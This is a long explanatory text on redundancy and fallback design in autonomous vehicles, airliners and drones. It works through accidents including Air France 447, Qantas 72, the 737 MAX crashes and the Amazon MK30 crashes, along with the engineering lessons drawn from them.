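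Three channels with voting have a similar weakness and also need repair. If each channel still works with probability *r*, at least two of the three work with probability 3*r*² − 2*r*³, which is higher than *r* only while *r* is above one half. If each channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours and is never repaired, *r* falls to one half after about 6,900 hours. After that, a single channel is more likely to be working than the voting system. Julitz and colleagues found the same effect in their model. A vehicle should therefore check every channel before a trip and not set off if one is broken.

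### Why learned channels can share a mistake

Learned channels can share gaps in their training, just as hardware channels can share a power supply. Two neural networks trained on images that never show a person lying on the road may both miss one, even if they run on separate computers. Both may report high confidence, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) gives an example of this kind of failure. A system compares two temperature sensors and enters a safe state if they differ by 5°C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction by similar amounts, the difference stays below 5°C and the system does not detect the fault.

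Neural networks have behaved this way in an experiment. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks of different designs, all trained on the same large image collection, made mistakes on the same images far more often than chance would predict. The networks were classifying still images, so the result doesn't show what share of a car's failures would affect its main and backup systems together.

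Using different types of sensor reduces the problem but does not remove it. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to tell stationary objects from the background. In their worked example, three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate the sensors' miss probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ if the misses are independent, which they may not be when sensors share a weakness.

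Suppose instead that the radar and lidar both misclassify a stationary person as background in one encounter in 2,000. The probability of a miss is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁴, more than 45 times the estimate that assumes independent errors. Even if the camera detects the person in those cases, the other two channels outvote it.

Werling and colleagues respond by training the channels in their example on separately collected data and by measuring each sensor's performance in the same type of scene. Separate data helps only if the collections have different gaps. Two fleets driving the same motorways will probably both record few people lying on the road. A rule-based channel, like the one Aslam and colleagues propose, uses no training data, although its rules can have gaps too.

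### Garmin Autoland: a fallback that flies on

Garmin Autoland is a fallback for an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It then takes these steps:

1. It chooses an airport, taking into account runway length, weather and fuel.
2. It plans a route that avoids high ground and bad weather.
3. It announces the emergency by radio and flies the approach.
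4. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

Garmin Autoland's first emergency use was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 was flying from Aspen, Colorado, to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver when the cabin rapidly lost pressure, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aircraft was at 23,000 feet, where a person without extra oxygen can fly safely for only a few minutes. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft without injuries.

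Both pilots were conscious. They put on oxygen masks and, because conditions were complex, let Autoland continue while they monitored it. Early reports left their condition unclear. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration said only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system had activated.

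The alarm was therefore false if its purpose was to detect an incapacitated pilot. But the reaction did little harm, because it took the aircraft to a runway and the pilots could have cancelled it. Waiting for proof that they were unconscious would have been much riskier if they had been alone without oxygen.

The landing shows that a machine can carry out a long fallback in a real emergency, but one case can't establish a failure rate. Autoland was also flying a largely healthy aircraft. It replaces the pilot but still relies on the engines, flight controls and navigation, so it would be less help if false position data had caused the emergency. Airliners face a separate problem when their own measurements disagree.

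According to King Air Magazine, the aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025. An old design can therefore gain a fallback, at least when its existing controls are reliable enough for the fallback to use.

### Redundancy or a simpler system?

Extra channels make dangerous failures rarer but ordinary faults more common. If each channel fails about once every 10,000 hours, three channels produce a fault about every 3,300 hours, and each fault may end a trip and require a repair. Voting can also interrupt trips when nothing has failed. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that different perception systems often disagree in harmless ways, which can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. Making the channels more different reduces the mistakes they share but makes these disagreements more frequent.

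Designers can save parts by duplicating only some functions, but the system then needs logic to choose among several fallback modes. One design in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) has three besides normal operation. A mistake in this logic could disconnect a healthy channel. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), the logic must meet level D and select the right channel within the fault-tolerant time interval.

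The alternative is to operate only where stopping is safe. A shuttle travelling at 15 km/h on a private site can brake at 3 m/s² and stop within 1.4 seconds and 2.9 metres. Spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails could stop it without a second computer. A full set of redundant channels would add cost and faults to such a shuttle for little benefit.

Limiting what a vehicle does can also help on public roads. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate, so the engineers remove the feature instead of adding sensors. BMW's 60 km/h limit also helps, because braking at 4 m/s² from that speed takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres, compared with 7 seconds and 97 metres from 100 km/h. Even at 60 km/h, BMW's engineers considered separate sensor channels necessary.

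Restricting operation is the better first choice because it removes the need for a long fallback, while redundancy only makes the fallback more likely to work. However, aircraft cannot be restricted in this way, and the restriction would defeat the purpose of a long-distance lorry. These vehicles need redundancy, but they can still avoid relying on their last healthy channel in the most dangerous places. A lorry that loses one of its two steering channels before a tunnel should stop at the last lay-by before the entrance. If it is already inside, it should continue to the exit on the remaining channel.

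## What do airliners do when their air data disagree?

Like the lorry in the tunnel, an airliner in cruise must keep moving after a fault, and its pilots need to know its airspeed. If it flies too slowly, its wings stall and lose much of their lift, and flying too fast can damage its structure. The margins can be narrow. On an Airbus A330 in cruise, the upper limit is about 10 knots above the current speed and the lowest recommended speed is about 30 knots below it, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

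### How an airliner measures speed and angle of attack

A Pitot probe is a tube that faces forward and measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure caused by the aircraft's motion. Other sensors measure the surrounding (static) pressure alone. A computer works out the airspeed from the difference. At low speeds, with total pressure *p*ₜ, static pressure *p*ₛ and air density ρ, the formula is:

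*v* = √(2(*p*ₜ − *p*ₛ)/ρ)

Airliners calculate airspeed from the square root of a pressure difference and correct for the compression of air at high speed. A drop in the displayed speed from 275 to 60 knots therefore means that the pressure difference has fallen by about 95%. Ice inside the pressure probe can cause such a drop while the aircraft's actual speed stays the same.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Small vanes on the fuselage measure it by turning with the airflow. A wing stalls when this angle is too large, at any airspeed. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch of the nose minus the angle of the flight path. An aircraft with its nose 5° up has an angle of attack of about 5° in level flight, but about 15° if it is descending at 10°.

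### How the computers compare three sources

The A330 has three Pitot probes, each feeding a separate air data computer. Its flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeeds. If one airspeed differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both.

Ice can block several probes at once, which voting may miss, so the A330's computers also react if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. That would be a deceleration of about 1.6 times gravity, which an airliner can't reach in normal flight.

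The autopilot needs at least two valid air data sources. Without them, it disconnects, and so does the autothrust, which controls engine power. The engines stay at their current power until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses a button on them.

Disconnecting the automatic controls makes sense when no two airspeed sources agree, because the computers can't determine which one is right. A controller acting on a false reading of 60 knots would try to speed up an aircraft that might already be near its upper speed limit. Pilots can still fly by pitch and engine power, which don't depend on the probes.

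### Airbus laws and Boeing modes

On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. When the computers lose data or equipment they need, they switch to a simpler law with fewer protections. The table shows the A330's laws. "Load factor" is lift divided by weight, and passengers feel it as heaviness or lightness.

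| Law | What the sidestick controls | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor and rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor and rate of roll | Fewer limits, and a stall warning instead of a limit on angle of attack |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor, but ailerons and spoilers directly | Fewer limits, and a stall warning instead of a limit on angle of attack |
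| Direct | The position of each control surface | None, apart from warnings |

The loss of the angle-of-attack limit matters most here. In normal law, the computers keep the wing below the stalling angle even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, but in alternate law the same action can stall the aircraft.

Boeing's 777 and 787 have three flight control modes: normal, secondary and direct. In normal mode, the control column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, but a pilot can override this by pulling hard enough. Secondary mode removes such protections and the autopilot, and direct mode simplifies the controls further. The older 737 design has no equivalent modes. If the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings differ by more than 5 knots for 5 seconds, the pilots see a message and must compare both readings with a standby instrument.

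### Air France 447: a handover the crew could not use

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Two copilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes. Such crystals bounce off the outside of an aircraft, leaving no visible ice, but they can build up inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them. The blockage usually lasts one or two minutes.

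| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. One copilot takes control and pulls the nose up. The left speed display drops from about 275 to 60 knots, and the computers switch to alternate law. |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The left display is correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet. |
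| 46 s | A continuous stall warning starts. The pilot flying selects full thrust but keeps raising the nose, and the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 97 s | The captain returns. Within seconds, the recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again. |
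| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The automation gave up control for a sound reason, and the Flight Safety Foundation says it reacted as designed. But BEA found that no message to the crew identified the airspeed as unreliable, although the computers had switched control laws because of a check designed to detect iced probes. The messages did give a maximum speed, which may have led the crew to fear flying too fast. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

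The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, may also have made matters worse. It disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and reappeared automatically when two of them matched. Its target was then a climb of 1,400 feet a minute instead of the cruising altitude. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow its guidance.

The stall warning was misleading too. It stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and returned when the pilot lowered the nose. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but a pilot who relied on the warning would have concluded that it was a mistake.

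The aircraft still had enough good data to detect the stall without its Pitot probes. The last recorded values were a pitch of 16° nose-up, a descent of 10,912 feet a minute and a ground speed of 107 knots. The vertical and horizontal speeds were almost equal, so the aircraft was falling at about 45° with an angle of attack of roughly 61°. This ignores wind, but even a 30-knot wind would leave the angle of attack above 50°.

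All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but at low altitude and without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. Like many drivers in takeover experiments, the pilot flying acted at once, before he understood the situation. BEA attributes the size of his control inputs partly to the emotional shock of the unexpected disconnection.

BEA studied other flights that had lost airspeed in cruise and found that their crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for it either, so this crew was not necessarily unusually poor. Those other flights ended safely, which suggests that a handover often works if the pilots leave a stable aircraft mostly alone.

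### The 2026 judgment

In 2023, a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the crash after finding errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the accident, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

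Airways reports that the court considered the accident preventable because the risks of iced probes and inadequate training were already known. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, and noted that the judgment went against the public prosecutor's submissions.

The judgment does not contradict BEA's list of causes, which includes the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. BEA investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a company can be legally responsible for an accident in which pilots made mistakes if it should have prepared them better. For a designer, the judgment means that handing control to a human may not transfer the liability.

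### Qantas 72: spikes that got past the filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values in short bursts. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reported that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

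FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The recorded load factor reached −0.8. At a constant −0.8, an unbelted passenger would hit a ceiling one metre overhead in about half a second, so no pilot could have intervened in time. A second, milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes later.

The two other air data units were working, and taking the middle of the three values would have excluded the bad one. However, the computers processed angle of attack differently from airspeed. When they detected a spike, they held an earlier good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to current data. This worked for a single spike and for a steady fault, but if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the false value.

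This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, according to the ATSB's findings as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. A test programme that sampled faults at random would have been very unlikely to find it. The investigators never established what triggered the false data, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. Airbus could still fix the aircraft, because it only had to make the computers tolerate such data. The ATSB (2011) says the redesigned algorithm is not affected by incorrect data from any single unit.

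### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a function that kept acting

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

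Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators found that a replacement sensor on the left side read about 21° too high because it was miscalibrated. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at a time. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they let go. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

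The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and continued to their destination. Pilots could therefore survive the fault, but only if they recognised it among several other warnings. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, because the computers use that angle to correct their pressure measurements.

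Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor gave a false reading of about 75° shortly after take-off. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, whereas the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. In either case, comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error.

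Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly to an unwanted MCAS command, but in 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alerts a failed sensor would cause. Air France's simulator exercise had a similar gap, so both companies overestimated how clear the problem would be to a crew.

### JetBlue 1230: bad data inside the computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds. The upset probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer to another, according to BEA's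 *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

Nobody has reported a faulty probe in this case. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that airliners defend against this mainly by voting among redundant channels. Software can add a second defence. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, the developers kept three copies of critical data and used the two good copies to repair a corrupted one.

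Daniels suspects that a recent software version, L104, added a function that the other channels did not check, but the NTSB has not published a final cause. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing the two companies dispute the role of radiation and blame the switch between computers. Both explanations could be partly right, since corrupted data might have caused the switch.

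On 28 November 2025, regulators still had no definite answer, but they ordered airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before its aircraft's next passenger flight. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. According to ch-aviation, most needed their previous software reinstalled, which took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. In the United States, about 550 aircraft needed the change, at an estimated labour cost of $255 each, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

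The quick response was reasonable because the worst case was a control movement strong enough to break the aircraft, and the fix was cheap. The order still applies in updated form. The European regulator's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026), dated 8 July, keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install approved later versions as well as the older one.

### Drills, backup speeds and training for surprise

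Pilots who lose reliable airspeed are now taught a simple drill in which they turn off the automatic systems, then set a known pitch and engine power. On many Airbus aircraft above 10,000 feet, the initial values are 5° nose-up and climb power. On a 737 with its flaps up, they are 4° and 75% fan speed. These settings keep the aircraft within safe limits while the pilots find more exact values in a table. If the aircraft was already cruising steadily, they can keep the settings it had. The Air France crew raised the pitch from about 2.5° before the alarm to 11° within about ten seconds.

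Airbus also offers a backup speed scale, which uses the angle of attack to show whether the aircraft is too slow, too fast or in between. On the A330, it replaces the normal speed display when the pilots switch off all three air data units. It is not intended for high altitude, so it would not have solved Air France 447's problem at 35,000 feet.

The Boeing 787 can calculate a synthetic airspeed, which is an estimate that doesn't need the Pitot probes. In level flight, lift equals weight *W*. If *S* is the wing area and *C* is the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack, then:

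*v* = √(2*W*/(ρ*SC*))

The calculated airspeed is sensitive to errors in the angle of attack. Suppose, with invented but plausible values, that *C* is 0.45 at 275 knots and rises by 0.1 for each degree. If the sensor reads one degree too high, the calculated airspeed would be 249 knots instead of 275. That is accurate enough to expose a false reading of 60 knots, but not accurate enough for flying close to a limit.

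Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps up, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. A majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between two sensors, so a US law of December 2022 requires an additional, calculated source of angle of attack. Airlines must add it to existing 737 MAX aircraft within three years after regulators certify the largest version, the MAX 10.

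Certification rules in Europe and the United States now also cover ice crystals, which older probe tests did not represent well. Both jurisdictions have also changed pilot training. US airline pilots must practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall. European training in recovering from upsets includes managing startle, the immediate reflex to a shock, and surprise, the slower confusion when events don't match expectations. Simulator training is limited because pilots who expect an emergency are less surprised by it.

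### Should the autopilot stay on?

The four cases support different answers. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew with a problem they couldn't solve. On the Qantas, Boeing and JetBlue aircraft, the automation acted on data it should have rejected. The cases also differ in how long the pilots had to respond, but in at least three the aircraft had better data on board.

| Case | Time for pilots to respond | Better data on board |
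|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 s before the continuous stall warning | Pitch, vertical speed and ground speed |
| Qantas 72 | Less than 2 s | Two other air data units |
| 737 MAX | Several minutes, with repeated commands | The second angle-of-attack sensor |
| JetBlue 1230 | 4 to 5 s | Not yet known |

The case for keeping the autopilot on is strongest in cruise. A probe blockage usually clears within two minutes, and until then the aircraft needs to do little except hold its pitch and power. The computers could also estimate airspeed from ground speed and the last known wind. At a true airspeed of 470 knots, a 20-knot change in the wind would cause an error of about 4%, or 11 knots on a display reading 275. That error exceeds the 10-knot margin below the upper limit but is less than half of the margin above the lowest recommended speed. The JetBlue flight also offers some support, since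 its autopilot ended the upset without help.

The main argument against replacing a suspect measurement with an estimate is that both can fail together. A synthetic airspeed based on angle of attack would have been useless on the 737 MAX flights, where the angle-of-attack readings were wrong. An autopilot that compensates without alerting the pilots may also hide a worsening fault, as may a car that only slows down. Automatic functions can also do harm faster than pilots can respond, as they did on Qantas 72.

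The best compromise is to keep the autopilot on but limit what it may do. It would hold the existing pitch and power, avoid large or sudden movements, and immediately alert the pilots that the airspeed is unreliable. It would disconnect if the airspeed estimate conflicted with an independent source, such as the angle of attack calculated from pitch and flight path. Any function that can push the nose down hard should act only when independent sensors agree.

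Nobody has a good count of how often each approach would fail, and most crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise managed without such help. But holding a steady pitch for two minutes carries little risk at 35,000 feet. If the probes were still blocked after that, the pilots would take over a level aircraft, already knowing which instrument to distrust.

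## What does an uncrewed aircraft do when it loses its link, its position or its sensing?

A drone that loses its link, its position or its sensing can usually still use the other two, so the best reaction depends on what is left. A delivery drone relies on a radio link to a pilot who may be several kilometres away, on satellites for its position, and on cameras, lidar or radar to detect obstacles and other aircraft. Because it may fly at only 60 metres, it may have less time to react than an airliner with blocked probes at 35,000 feet, which has minutes to spare and pilots on board.

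### Lost link

An uncrewed aircraft has lost its link when the command connection to its pilot fails. The ground station and the aircraft normally exchange short messages many times a minute. When the messages stop, the aircraft starts a timer instead of reacting at once, because most gaps are brief, such as when a building blocks the signal for a moment.

Suppose a drone flying at 60 km/h has ten link gaps an hour, with exponentially distributed lengths averaging 2 seconds. A longer timer prevents most needless reactions but lets the drone fly further without supervision.

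| Timer | Distance flown before it expires | Needless reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 83 m | About 8 in 10 hours |
| 10 s | 167 m | About 1 in 15 hours |
| 20 s | 333 m | About 1 in 2,200 hours |

When the timer expires, a typical aircraft follows a plan that its operator loaded before the flight:

1. It climbs or turns to a set height and heading, which may also restore the radio signal.
2. It flies to a holding point and circles there for a set time.
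3. If the link is still down, it follows a stored route home or to another landing site.
4. It lands by itself.

Air traffic controllers cannot instruct an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link. They can only move other aircraft out of its way, so they need to know its planned route and height, how long it will hold and where it will land. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft with a transponder, the device that reports its identity and height to radar, can signal a lost link with the code 7400.

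The plan can also be wrong for the situation if something other than the link has failed. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB found that the pilot's console had locked up and that the pilot moved control to a second console without following the checklist. A lever on that console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot then shut down the ground link so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. Without engine power, the aircraft could only descend, and it hit the ground without injuring anyone.

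### Lost satellite positioning

Without satellites, an aircraft can estimate its position from inertial sensors, as Boeing's experimental taxiing aircraft could, but the error grows quickly. If *b* is a constant error in the measured acceleration, ω a constant drift in the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the position error after time *t* is roughly:

½*bt*² + *g*ω*t*³/6

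The second term arises because a drifting gyroscope gives the wrong tilt, and the computer then counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. The table assumes *b* = 0.01 m/s², a drift of 10° an hour and a speed of 60 km/h.

| Method | Error after 1 minute | Error after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors alone | 35 m | 2,600 m |
| Airspeed and compass, with the wind estimate wrong by 3 m/s | 180 m | 900 m |
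| Visual odometry, with an error of 2% of the distance flown | 20 m | 100 m |

Visual odometry estimates the aircraft's movement from how the ground shifts between camera images. It does best here, but its error still grows with distance. Matching the camera image to stored pictures of the ground can remove that error. The research drone that Hook and Skoog present, which weighs up to 115 pounds (52 kg), includes both methods in its design. Neither works well over open water or in fog, and both may share a camera with the landing system.

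Returning home is the usual reaction to a lost link, but it may be impossible without satellite positioning, because the aircraft finds home by its coordinates. After five minutes on inertial sensors alone, the drone in the table could be in a different part of town from its estimated position. If its link still works, a pilot may be able to guide it by video, but jamming can remove the link and the satellite signal together. Without a pilot's help, the drone should land nearby while its position estimate is still good.

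### Choosing a place to land

A drone that cannot reach a prepared landing site has to find its own. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that uses a neural network to label the image from its downward-facing camera. Each label has a risk score, such as 0 for grass and 4 for people or vehicles. The drone stores the highest score for each spot on the ground since the emergency began, so a road still counts as risky after a car has passed. It then looks for a spot that is both low-risk and close, and pauses its descent if the chosen spot keeps shifting.

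In four urban scenes, with 100 runs per test, this method succeeded in 90–100% of landings, compared with 45–86% for randomly chosen spots. The tests used simulated aircraft moving over recorded video, and counted a landing as a success if the ground was clear within half a metre. In one scene with moving traffic, 93% of landings succeeded, but a third had a hazard within 2 metres. The neural network also judged the results, from a virtual camera at 30 metres, so the score would miss any hazard the network failed to recognise from there.

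*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a more gradual way to build confidence that a landing site is safe. The drone combines evidence about flatness, slope and obstacles from many images, and rejects any area smaller than it needs. Suppose a site starts with even odds of being safe and each favourable image triples them. After three such images the probability is 27/28, or 96%, and one equally strong unfavourable image lowers it only to 90%. This calculation treats each image as independent evidence, so it would be unreliable if a dirty lens affected every image. The team tested the method in a laboratory and in simulation.

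Language models can also choose a landing site, as FORTRESS does before an alarm. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a system using GPT-5 succeeded in 100% of selected scenarios, but each had one clearly safe option. Real cities seldom offer one, because a flat road may carry traffic and a roof may be cluttered. The paper therefore also includes harder tests across a simulated city.

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a procedure called a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or multiple system failures can trigger it. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands, and a recovery team collects it. Amazon compares the procedure to an airliner's diversion in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating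 Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. In November 2025, an MK30 made a safe contingent landing in Waco, Texas, after clipping an internet cable. The propellers were damaged, but nobody was hurt.

### Detecting other aircraft

A detect-and-avoid system finds other aircraft and steers away from them. Some aircraft broadcast their position by radio, using a system called ADS-B. To detect the others, a drone needs radar, cameras or microphones. If a light aircraft at 180 km/h and a drone at 60 km/h approach head-on, a camera with a range of 1 km detects the aircraft 15 seconds before a collision. Descending 30 metres at 3 m/s takes 10 seconds. A drone that has lost this sensing should therefore descend and land before another aircraft comes near, rather than wait for a warning.

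Descending can also be dangerous. In an Amazon test on 21 February 2025, staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above an MK30 delivery drone, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. An avoidance system therefore needs to check the space the aircraft is about to enter.

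Sensing can also fail in the same way on several aircraft. FLYING reports that in October 2025 two MK30s struck the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was looking into the first collision.

### Two drones that cut their motors in the air

Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart on 16 December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which is based partly on NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings led the software to treat both drones as having landed, and each cut power to all six propellers in mid-air. The first was at 217 feet (66 metres), returning to its pad after dropping its package, and the second was at 183 feet (56 metres). Ignoring air resistance, the first would have hit the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 130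 km/h.

The NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. It is less clear whether rain contributed. Claims Journal describes light rain and says the update had made the lidar more sensitive to it, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area.

The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs that pushed in when it touched the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the missing sensors. It has since changed the altitude system to use several inputs, and the FAA approved the updates in March 2025.

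Other ground sensors can fail too. In June 2019, an experimental passenger aircraft built by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed while landing itself in Manassas, Virginia. The NTSB found that severe vibration had triggered the aircraft's ground-sensing system, which switched the autopilot to "ground" mode and slowed the rotors.

A better rule would require several kinds of evidence before the motors stop, including a height consistent with the recent flight. A drone descending at 3 m/s needs 22 seconds to reach the ground from 66 metres, so a sudden height reading of zero should count as a sensor fault. Keeping the motors running for a few extra seconds after a real landing does little harm compared with stopping them in flight, although exposed propellers are dangerous if someone is close.

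### From holding to flight termination

An uncrewed aircraft's reactions also form a ladder:

1. Hold position or circle while trying to restore what is missing.
2. Return home or divert to a prepared landing site.
3. Land nearby, at a site the aircraft has chosen itself.
4. Open a parachute.
5. Terminate the flight, which usually means cutting the motors so that the aircraft comes down at once.

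Deploying a parachute is often combined with flight termination, because the motors have to stop before the lines can tangle in them. A 10 kg drone that falls from 60 metres hits the ground with about 5,900 joules of energy if air resistance is ignored. Under a parachute at 5 m/s, it lands with 125 joules. However, the parachute makes the landing place less predictable, because the descent takes 12 seconds and a wind of 8 m/s would carry the drone 96 metres in that time. Without the parachute, a drone moving at 60 km/h would land about 58 metres ahead.

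### SORA: how far a failing drone may travel

European regulators make these distances part of flight approval. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for drone flights that carry more than minimal risk. SORA divides the area into zones.

| Zone | What it is for | Reaction |
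|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | Standard procedures |
| Contingency volume | Airspace around the flight geography, for abnormal situations | Return to the flight geography or land safely |
| Ground risk buffer | Ground around the contingency volume, where an aircraft that has left it should come down | Emergency procedures, such as flight termination |

Emergency procedures should start as soon as the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume. SORA counts an unplanned termination as a loss of control even if the drone has not reached that edge, so an operator cannot treat termination as a routine way to end a flight.

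The simplest buffer is as wide as the aircraft's flying height, according to EASA slides. At 60 metres, this "1:1" buffer just covers the 58-metre fall in the example but not the 96-metre parachute drift. Operators may calculate a different buffer that accounts for wind, delays and parachutes, and they must recheck its size if a parachute changes the descent.

The size of the contingency volume depends on how quickly a drone can stop. If a drone at 60 km/h takes 3 seconds to react and brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 96 metres to stop. A drone that has lost satellite positioning and misjudges the wind by 3 m/s drifts that far in 32 seconds, and it may not detect that it has crossed the edge. The drone therefore needs a time limit on flying without a reliable position, as well as a boundary. The termination system also has to work without the normal link, either automatically or through a separate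 radio.

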